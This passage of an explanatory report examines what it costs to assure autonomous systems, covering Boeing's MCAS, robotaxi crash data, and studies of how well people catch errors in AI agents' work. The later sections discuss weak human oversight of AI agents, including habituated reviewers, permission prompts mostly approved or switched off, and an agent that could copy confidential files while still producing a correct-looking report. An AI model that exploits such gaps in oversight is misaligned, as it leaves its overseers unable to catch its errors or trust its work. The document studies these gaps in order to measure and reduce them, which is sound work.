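| After the grounding | As in 2016 | Two sensors that agree | Once per event, and never more than pilots can counter with the control column |

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Engineers may allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It kept the grade after the 2016 change, although the software could now move the tail four times as far. A catastrophic grade would have forced a different design, because MCAS now relied on a single sensor and aviation authorities don't accept designs in which a single failure can destroy the aircraft.

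The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that reading would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots would have to diagnose several problems at once. Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019) found that the stabiliser never reached the new limit of 2.5 degrees in these tests.

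Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, according to the House transportation committee (2020), one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The FAA was poorly placed to object because Boeing had not sent it certification documents describing the 2016 change to MCAS. Key FAA certification engineers later told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had not known of the change.

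Boeing had assumed that pilots, who played the role of the clerk in the invoice example, had a very high catch rate, and never measured it under realistic conditions. Investigators know of three airline crews who faced a false activation. One recovered, with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The next day, on 29 October 2018, the same aircraft crashed as Lion Air flight 610, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Three crews are a tiny sample, but one recovery in three is far below the rate that the "major" grade assumed.

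More checking of the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. The missing work was validation, and Boeing could have done much of it in a simulator. Boeing also knew of a safer design, since the tanker it built for the US Air Force has a version of MCAS that compares two sensors.

#### What it cost

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at about $18.6 billion: $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and $4 billion for running its factory abnormally slowly. A year later, it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Of that, $1.77 billion was for airlines and may overlap with the earlier compensation,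 so the two totals shouldn't be added. Neither total includes lost orders or the value of the lives lost.

It is fairer to judge the cost of testing against the chance of a disaster as it stood in 2016 than with hindsight, which makes almost any amount look cheap. If a proper reassessment and a second sensor input had cost $50 million (an illustrative figure), they would have paid for themselves by lowering the chance of an $18.6 billion loss by 0.27 percentage points. However, Boeing had commercial reasons not to look too closely. According to the House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, and drawing attention to a powerful new system would have made that training more likely.

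### Selection and confounding

Weapon programmes with little autonomy also overrun, so the MQ-25, Triton, ORCA and MCAS do not by themselves show that autonomy makes assurance ruinously expensive. In GAO's 2026 assessment, 46 of the 72 major programmes with cost data (64%) reported increases. The Ship to Shore Connector has breached the legal threshold for critical cost growth twice in five years, partly because planners based their first estimate on an older craft that turned out to be too different. The Army has also tried and failed three times to make augmented-reality headgear for soldiers operational (GAO, 2026).

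Because cost increases are already so common, one more overrun is very weak evidence that autonomy makes them more likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that autonomy raises the probability of a cost increase from 64% to 80%. Seeing one autonomous programme report an increase should raise their confidence only to 56%.

The cases are also a skewed sample. GAO concentrates on the costliest programmes, and accident investigators start work after a crash. Older 737s have long had another system that moves the stabiliser on its own, but it works uneventfully and has not been the subject of a congressional report. A list of famous failures leaves out delegated functions that were cheap to assure and caused no trouble, so it will overstate the cost and danger of autonomy.

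Even within the sample, the programmes differ in too many ways to isolate the cost of autonomy. The MQ-25 is a new aircraft with a fixed-price contract, and a strike stopped work at its factory for about three months. Comparing its costs with those of a crewed tanker would not separate these factors from the effect of removing the pilot. The MCAS case is more informative because the aircraft, the manufacturer and the regulator stayed the same while the software's authority grew. If companies recorded the hours they spent on assurance before and after each change like this, a few dozen records would be better evidence of the cost of autonomy than another decade of data on cost overruns.

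## What robotaxi fleets show

Similar driving technology runs in private cars whose owners must watch the road, in test cars with a paid safety driver, and in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Comparing the three is only a rough experiment, because companies choose when to remove the driver and usually improve the software first. Still, the fleets have now driven far enough that some questions about safety and a few about cost can be answered.

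### Taking out the driver

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes California's three permit stages: testing with a safety driver in the car, testing with only remote supervision, and commercial service. The table also includes ordinary driver assistance for comparison.

| Stage | Who can correct the car | Labour | Main assurance work added |
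|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance in a private car | The owner, who must keep watching | Unpaid | Making sure that owners do watch |
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained employee at the wheel | One person per car | Training drivers, reporting mileage, takeovers and crashes |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff, when the car asks for help | A few people per hundred cars | Showing that the car can stop safely alone, training remote staff, securing the link |
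| Commercial service | The same remote staff | Much the same | A further permit to carry passengers, checks on each software release |

Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet, also carries only its own employees in driverless cars before it opens its service in a city to the public.

Removing the safety driver eliminates nearly all the labour, but the driver can no longer catch the car's mistakes. Waymo once estimated the driver's catch rate in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel and 65,000 driverless miles. Whenever an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. They counted 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and another 29 that the operators had probably prevented.

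The operators therefore caught about 62% of the contacts. By the formula for removing a supervisor, the required testing is 2.6 times as large without them. With only 47 events, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 47% to 74%, and the multiplier from 1.9 to 3.9. Most of the contacts were minor, and operators may be better or worse at preventing serious ones. The estimate also depends on the simulator's predictions of what other drivers would have done.

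Chen and Shladover compared real crash rates on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways. The table combines Cruise's unpaid and paid driverless service.

| Who was driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with safety drivers, 2020–22 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without drivers, 2022–23 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
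| Cruise without drivers, 2022–23 | 0.73 million | 44 | 60.5 |

Waymo's 14 driverless crashes are compatible with a true rate of 8 to 24 per million miles, so its cars could have become somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous without a driver. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had almost four times the crash rate of the supervised cars, a gap too large to be explained by chance. But the lack of a driver may not be the cause, because the supervised figure pools four companies whose software was at different stages and leaves out crashes that safety drivers prevented. Driverless cars also drove more at night, when the streets are quieter, and Uber's drivers may not have reported every minor crash. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to determine whether the automated cars were safer than people.

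### Crashes over 270 million miles

The samples are much larger now. Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). On 2 December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised driving. In November 2025, Baidu, Waymo's main Chinese rival, reported a total of about 87 million driverless miles.

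Waymo's researchers compare its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving in the same areas. They build the human benchmark from police reports and state mileage data, and adjust it for unreported crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied the first 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

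Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a different measure, third-party liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers from the same postal areas would have had about 78, and two injury claims instead of 26. The reductions were only slightly smaller when Waymo was compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

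| Evidence | Outcome | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, 25.3 million miles | Property damage claims | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Swiss Re, 25.3 million miles | Injury claims | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| Journal study, 56.7 million miles | Crashes with a suspected serious injury | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Waymo's data to March 2026, 220 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 94% | 82% to 99% |
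| Waymo's data to June 2026, 270 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 82% | 79% to 84% |

The journal study published an interval. The other intervals are calculated from the number of events, taking the human benchmark as exact, so they are a little too narrow. For example, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes to March, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50.

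Waymo's employees wrote or helped to write all of these comparisons. That matters less than it might, because the company must report its crashes to federal regulators and insurance claims come from different records with different faults. Chen and Shladover criticised an early round of the Swiss Re work for estimating how far insured people drive and for combining data from San Francisco and Phoenix. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't depend on mileage, and its results agree with the large falls in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

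Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state now carry no passenger. A human-driven car always has an occupant who can get hurt, so Waymo would have fewer injuries per crash even if it drove no better. This can't account for the 93% fall in injury crashes with pedestrians, who are outside the car.

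Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the mapped city streets where they operate. The difference is fivefold, and a bias would have to be implausibly large to produce it, so the finding is now about as settled as such a claim can be. The evidence doesn't cover Tesla's cars, and Cruise's record shows that one company's result can't be assumed to carry over to another.

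#### Deaths and freeways

RAND's test for deaths required 275 million miles without one. Waymo has driven farther than that, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. The software was hardly to blame, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include this one. If the test is set up in advance to allow one death, it requires 435 million miles, and if it allows two, it requires 578 million. The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, provided that the two fall together.

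Freeway safety is even less settled, because Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It had already stopped freeway rides once that year after similar incidents, then made corrections and resumed them in late July.

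Waymo has since paused driverless freeway rides in every city and put specialists back at the wheel for freeway testing, so it is paying for drivers there again while it gathers more evidence. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, also cautioned that the software keeps changing, so older miles may not reflect how the current cars drive. More than a third of Waymo's 270 million miles are from the first half of 2026, which helps, but even those cover more than one software version.

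### The people who remain

Waymo's cars ask remote agents for advice when they meet something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo (2026) said that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, but many of the cars are parked at any moment. If moving cars average 25 miles per hour, about 950 would be moving at once, or about 14 per agent.

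At 25 miles an hour, safety drivers would need 160,000 hours to cover four million miles a week, while the remote agents work about 11,800. If both cost $40 an hour, using remote agents instead cuts the cost of supervision from $1.60 a mile to $0.12, saving about $310 million a year at early 2026 mileage. Half of the agents are in the Philippines, so their actual cost is probably lower. But the estimate excludes other support staff, such as the crews who retrieve stranded cars, and the cost per paid mile is higher because the cars often drive empty.

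In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, how often their agents help the vehicles. All seven declined to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo replied that the number was a trade secret and a poor guide to performance, since its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. It also said that requests per mile had fallen.

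The cars could need help often even with so few agents. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer one for every three miles the fleet drove. Cruise's staff seem to have helped its cars about that often. In 2023, The New York Times reported that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car.

The companies told Markey that their software can reject bad advice and, except at Tesla, stays in control of the car. As a last resort, Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information, which casts some doubt on the claim that the software can reject bad advice. Markey wants stricter rules and has an interest in such examples, but this one shows that a supervisor can add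 errors as well as catch them. Supervisors need assurance too. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, and Motional's initial training takes about 60 days.

### What the development money bought

General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise between 2016 and 2024. Waymo raised $16 billion in one funding round in February 2026. Neither company has published how much of the money went to assurance, and it isn't clear that an accountant could work it out.

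Miles driven with a safety driver expose faults for engineers to fix, and they also count as safety evidence once those faults are fixed. Motional told Markey that path plans reviewed by its remote assistance agents can become training data for the software, so the same wages pay for both supervision and development. The ability to stop safely without help, which a company must demonstrate before removing the driver, is also a feature passengers pay for.

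The total still gives an upper limit. A company that saved $1.48 a mile on supervision would need 6.8 billion miles to recover $10 billion, which would take more than 30 years at Waymo's pace in early 2026. Most of the work before release costs about the same for 100 cars as for 100,000, while the cost of safety drivers grows in proportion to the miles driven. Removing the driver therefore makes financial sense only for a company that expects to become very large, and a company with a small fleet may do better to keep paying safety drivers.

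### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have known she was under the car.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first public account and out of a report to federal regulators. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

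The two federal penalties came to $2 million, a tiny fraction of what General Motors had invested. The larger loss came in December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The crash was not the only reason, since General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. But without a permit in its home city, Cruise had little chance of catching up with Waymo. Engineers who estimate residual loss from injuries and repairs would have missed nearly all of these losses. Much of the damage followed from what Cruise told people after the crash, when an accurate report would have cost almost nothing.

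### The cost of waiting

Caution also does harm, because people keep crashing while regulators wait for better cars. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled American road deaths under rules that allowed driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% rule saved the most lives over the long run in every scenario, and in many the difference was more than half a million lives. Cars introduced early prevent few deaths at first, but in the model they spread sooner and keep improving.

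The model assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer. Showing this for deaths would take about 51 billion miles by the method in RAND's earlier mileage report. A regulator who adopted the rule would in practice rely on simulations, minor crashes and the developer's claims. Cruise also shows how early deployment can lead to more deaths later, if a bad crash takes a whole fleet off the road or puts people off the technology.

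Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets would satisfy even the 75% rule if deaths have fallen in proportion. Holding the cars back until the evidence on deaths is conclusive would mean about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drove instead.

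## The cost of people checking AI work

One Waymo remote agent can help many cars because the cars send a request when they need advice. An AI agent that writes software or a market report often gives no such signal. Its owner receives finished work that looks right and has to check whether it is. Some economists now think that this checking, more than AI's ability, will limit how much people can safely delegate.

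### Two costs and a gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task in the economy two prices. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people can.) The cost to automate is the price of having AI do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the price of having a person establish that the result is right:

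cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

Feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether work was good. It can be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment. More experienced people check work faster but also earn higher wages. If an expert works twice as fast as a colleague and charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

A firm gains from automating a task when the cost to automate is below a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its checking budget for that task. These conditions sort tasks into four zones:

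| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This number is slightly misleading because the two shares can cover different tasks. If AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, the gap is zero. But if only 35% of tasks are in both groups, a quarter of all tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat those tasks, which they call the "runaway risk zone", as the real source of danger.

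Firms may use AI in that zone because they keep the savings and bear only part of the losses. Suppose one invoice in 100 leads to a wrong payment that does $1,000 of damage. The company bears $200 of that, and its suppliers bear the rest. A check that catches every error is worth $10 per invoice overall but only $2 to the company. If the check costs $5, the company will skip it unless liability rules make it pay for more of the damage. Slow discovery of errors has a similar effect, since the manager who saved the $5 may have left by the time anyone finds the mistake.

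Economists studied the cost of checking work long before AI. In Jensen and Meckling's 1976 account of delegation, an owner gains from more monitoring only until the next dollar spent on it reduces residual loss by less than a dollar, so leaving some work unchecked can be good management. The newer model adds outsiders, whose losses the owner does not count.

In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, a borrower knows how a project turned out, and a lender can find out only by paying for an audit. The best contract in the basic model sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. This works because a borrower who reports success has to make the repayment. An AI agent makes no such payment when it reports success, so an owner who checks only when the agent reports trouble will miss every error the agent failed to detect.

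### Can human checking get cheaper?

Catalini and colleagues offer no estimates, so their model's conclusions are only as reliable as its premises. It is fairly safe to assume that computing gets cheaper and that firms respond to the costs they bear themselves. The model also assumes that people learn to check work by doing it, so firms that automate junior jobs reduce the future supply of experts. The paper supports this with a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with the argument, but it measures employment rather than skill at checking.

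The argument depends most on the premise that human checking can't get much cheaper. This is partly true by definition. Once a computer can do a check, such as running a test on a piece of code, the check counts in the model as ordinary execution rather than human verification. Human verification then includes only the checks that nobody has yet made cheap, so it could stay expensive even if the total cost of checking fell a long way. The paper describes mathematical proofs and protein structures as cases where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

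The formula also multiplies the wage by the whole feedback delay, on the grounds that the checker is responsible for the outcome throughout. That reasoning fits a venture capitalist better than a clerk, who doesn't spend 30 days checking just because suppliers take 30 days to complain about a missing payment. The delay is costly because the invoice company sends about 820 more payments before it learns that something is wrong.

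#### A better AI needs less checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person should spend on a check. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains an error, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ), so each extra minute helps less than the one before. An error costs *R* minutes to repair if the checker finds it and *c* minutes to deal with later if nobody does. The total expected time is lowest when

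*V* = κ ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

If the error rate is below *q*†, checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours, which puts *q*† at about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts that go out with an error |
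|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Checking can therefore take much less time even if people get no better at it. But until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked, a better AI saves time without reducing the number of errors that get through. The table also shows that a low catch rate can be sensible. Catching 15% of errors is reasonable if errors are rare and only moderately expensive, but not if a missed error could empty the company's bank account.

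The exact numbers depend on the assumed curve for finding errors, but the effect of trusting the AI too much does not. If the AI makes errors in more than 8.5% of drafts and the worker believes the rate is a tenth of what it is, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes a task. Once the missed errors are counted, the total loss is 33.5 minutes.

Having an expert review every output also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo takes an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Review takes more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand, which alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. When the expert also redoes the failures, the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Newer models leave fewer failures to redo, but even a perfect model could not exceed 3.6 times if the expert still reviewed every output at the same speed.

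#### Better tools for the checker

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking faster for people who use a web-browsing agent. With the existing display, which lists the agent's steps, people working with the agent gave the wrong answer to a question about the price of aquarium passes in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then built an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the existing display. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the increase in confidence is worrying.

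Giving people less to check works more reliably. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI tool wrote code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see these changes took 5.5% longer because they felt responsible for checking them too. Hiding the changes from reviewers by default eliminated the increase. The code's author still had to check each change, so some of the time saved for reviewers was work shifted to the author.

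### How many errors people catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through each session, saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An owner who removed reviewers like these would need only 16% more testing to keep the same rate of harm, according to the catch-rate multiplier.

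The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people at work may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher for these approvals to offer much protection.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured a more demanding kind of checking. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the visible tests but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. Participants were warned that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 defects that the visible tests missed and that had a recorded outcome.

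That average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra five minutes are a rough estimate of the time a successful check adds, but they include the repair, and the people who missed a defect might not have found it with five more minutes. In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so an owner will learn very little about missed defects by asking reviewers how sure they are.

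Feedback may help people fix hidden defects. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that increase could be due to practice. Participants also seemed more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

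Similar problems occur outside programming. In a study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo discusses, people who used AI on a task just beyond its ability finished faster than those without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed three scientific experiments run with teams of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. Other agents sometimes detected an error first, so a person working alone might have caught more.

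### How much time checking takes

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of how AI affects working time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

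In METR's trial, developers working on AI tasks spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 75% reported reading every line of it. A task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, including six minutes of checking and cleanup. The task would still take 65 minutes without that work, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. The trial may understate the total time spent checking, though, because METR recorded the developer's time but not that of the colleague who reviewed the finished code.

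The average is also a poor guide to any particular task. According to Lijo's reanalysis, the same data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part.

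Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for METR to count their hours per task. A company that wants to know what supervision costs will have the same difficulty once each employee watches several agents.

### What people do at work

In experiments, researchers choose how many errors the work contains, so they can measure the share that people catch. Records of real use show how people divide their attention, but not the share of errors they catch, because nobody knows how many they missed.

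Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom than new users do but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is plausible but hard to confirm from interruptions alone. Of the interruptions in its data, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions direct some of the supervisor's attention, as Waymo's cars do, but they help only with problems the agent detects.

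People seem to save their effort for decisions they find meaningful. According to Anthropic's later figures, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Nearly all the commands are harmless, and the best amount of time to spend checking each one may be close to zero, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users have stopped looking altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. A company that dropped the prompts but kept the review of plans would probably lose little protection and save its users a lot of clicking.

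#### Reviewing code that AI wrote

In most software teams, a second developer reviews each change before it goes into the product. AI-written changes often take more of this developer's effort. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that, in one set of C++ programs in commercial use, reviewers left 1.92 times as many comments on AI-written changes as on human-written ones, counting only comments that the author had to resolve before the change could go in. Developers later withdrew fewer of the AI-written changes, perhaps because the extra review caught more problems or because people had given AI the safer work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

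Reviewers may become less careful as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. But they could have learned which changes were safe to approve, and the study didn't count the bugs they let through. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval rose with experience, but it didn't find the expected decline in the language of the comments.

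On the other hand, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people were reviewing more. In a sample of public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, over half of the agent-written changes accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person to examine the code is the developer who gave the agent its instructions. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on how researchers classify that developer, who didn't write the code but isn't fully independent of it either.

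The growing amount of code makes thorough human review harder to sustain. Kwa (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Reading every line at the old speed would take eight times as many hours. Reviewers elsewhere are also struggling to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and those who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty than those who didn't. Teams with the worst backlogs may be the most eager to try AI review, so this doesn't prove that it fails to help.

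### Longer tasks and more authority

The drop in human involvement in Anthropic's data suggests that people mostly respond to longer and more complex tasks by checking a smaller share of the steps. Spending on checks can therefore stay flat while the cost of a thorough check rises. No study has yet measured what it would cost, as tasks get longer, to keep catching the same share of errors.

A thorough check of a longer task should take longer, if only because there is more to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone. For example, an agent may produce a correct report after copying confidential files to the wrong place. The paper also argues that testing behaviour over many steps costs much more than testing single answers.

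If the company gives its agent more authority, such as access to a larger account, the invoices take no longer to read, but a missed error costs more. In Lijo's model, raising the loss from a missed error from ten hours to a hundred adds about 11.6 minutes to the best checking time, and another tenfold rise adds about the same again. Checking time would then grow much more slowly than the stakes. This is encouraging, but it assumes that a patient checker eventually finds any error, and no amount of extra looking would expose a perfect forgery.

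#### Is there a reliability limit?

People often argue that agents will fail at long tasks no matter how they are supervised, because small errors accumulate. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

Agents have already done better than this arithmetic suggests. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If such a task consisted of 300 one-minute steps and any mistake made it fail, the agent would need a 99.77% chance of getting each step right. Many mistakes probably don't make the task fail, because agents run tests, notice failures and try again. In the X-ray experiments, the lead agent made the most errors and also caught many of its own. By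 August 2026, according to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight and receiving finished code for review by morning. We don't know from this customer account how often the code was right, but any limit on task length has risen a lot in a short time.

The gap between succeeding half the time and succeeding almost always is a more lasting problem. If failures arrive at a constant rate, an agent that succeeds at half of its five-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. An agent that succeeds at half of its 50-hour tasks would reach 99% at about 43 minutes, still far short of a day of unsupervised work. Agents that correct themselves needn't follow this pattern exactly, but they correct errors they can detect much more easily than hidden ones.

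Showing that an agent no longer needs checking also takes longer when its tasks are long. In Lijo's example, the failure-free test for an error rate of 0.85% requires 352 pieces of work at 95% confidence. At three minutes per invoice, checking them takes about 18 hours. If the tasks take five hours each, and checking takes the same share of task time as in GDPval, checking 352 of them takes about 490 hours.

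## What testing and auditing advanced AI costs

Checking a few hundred long tasks by hand takes hundreds of hours, so organisations that test AI agents prefer tasks that a computer can grade. They give the agent a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, in an environment where mistakes do no harm, and compare the results with known answers. Running one task costs anywhere from less than a cent to thousands of dollars.

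### From questions to projects

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. The most expensive model cost 150 times as much as the cheapest to read the same amount of text. For a single agent, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of eight such benchmarks at about $800 in fees.

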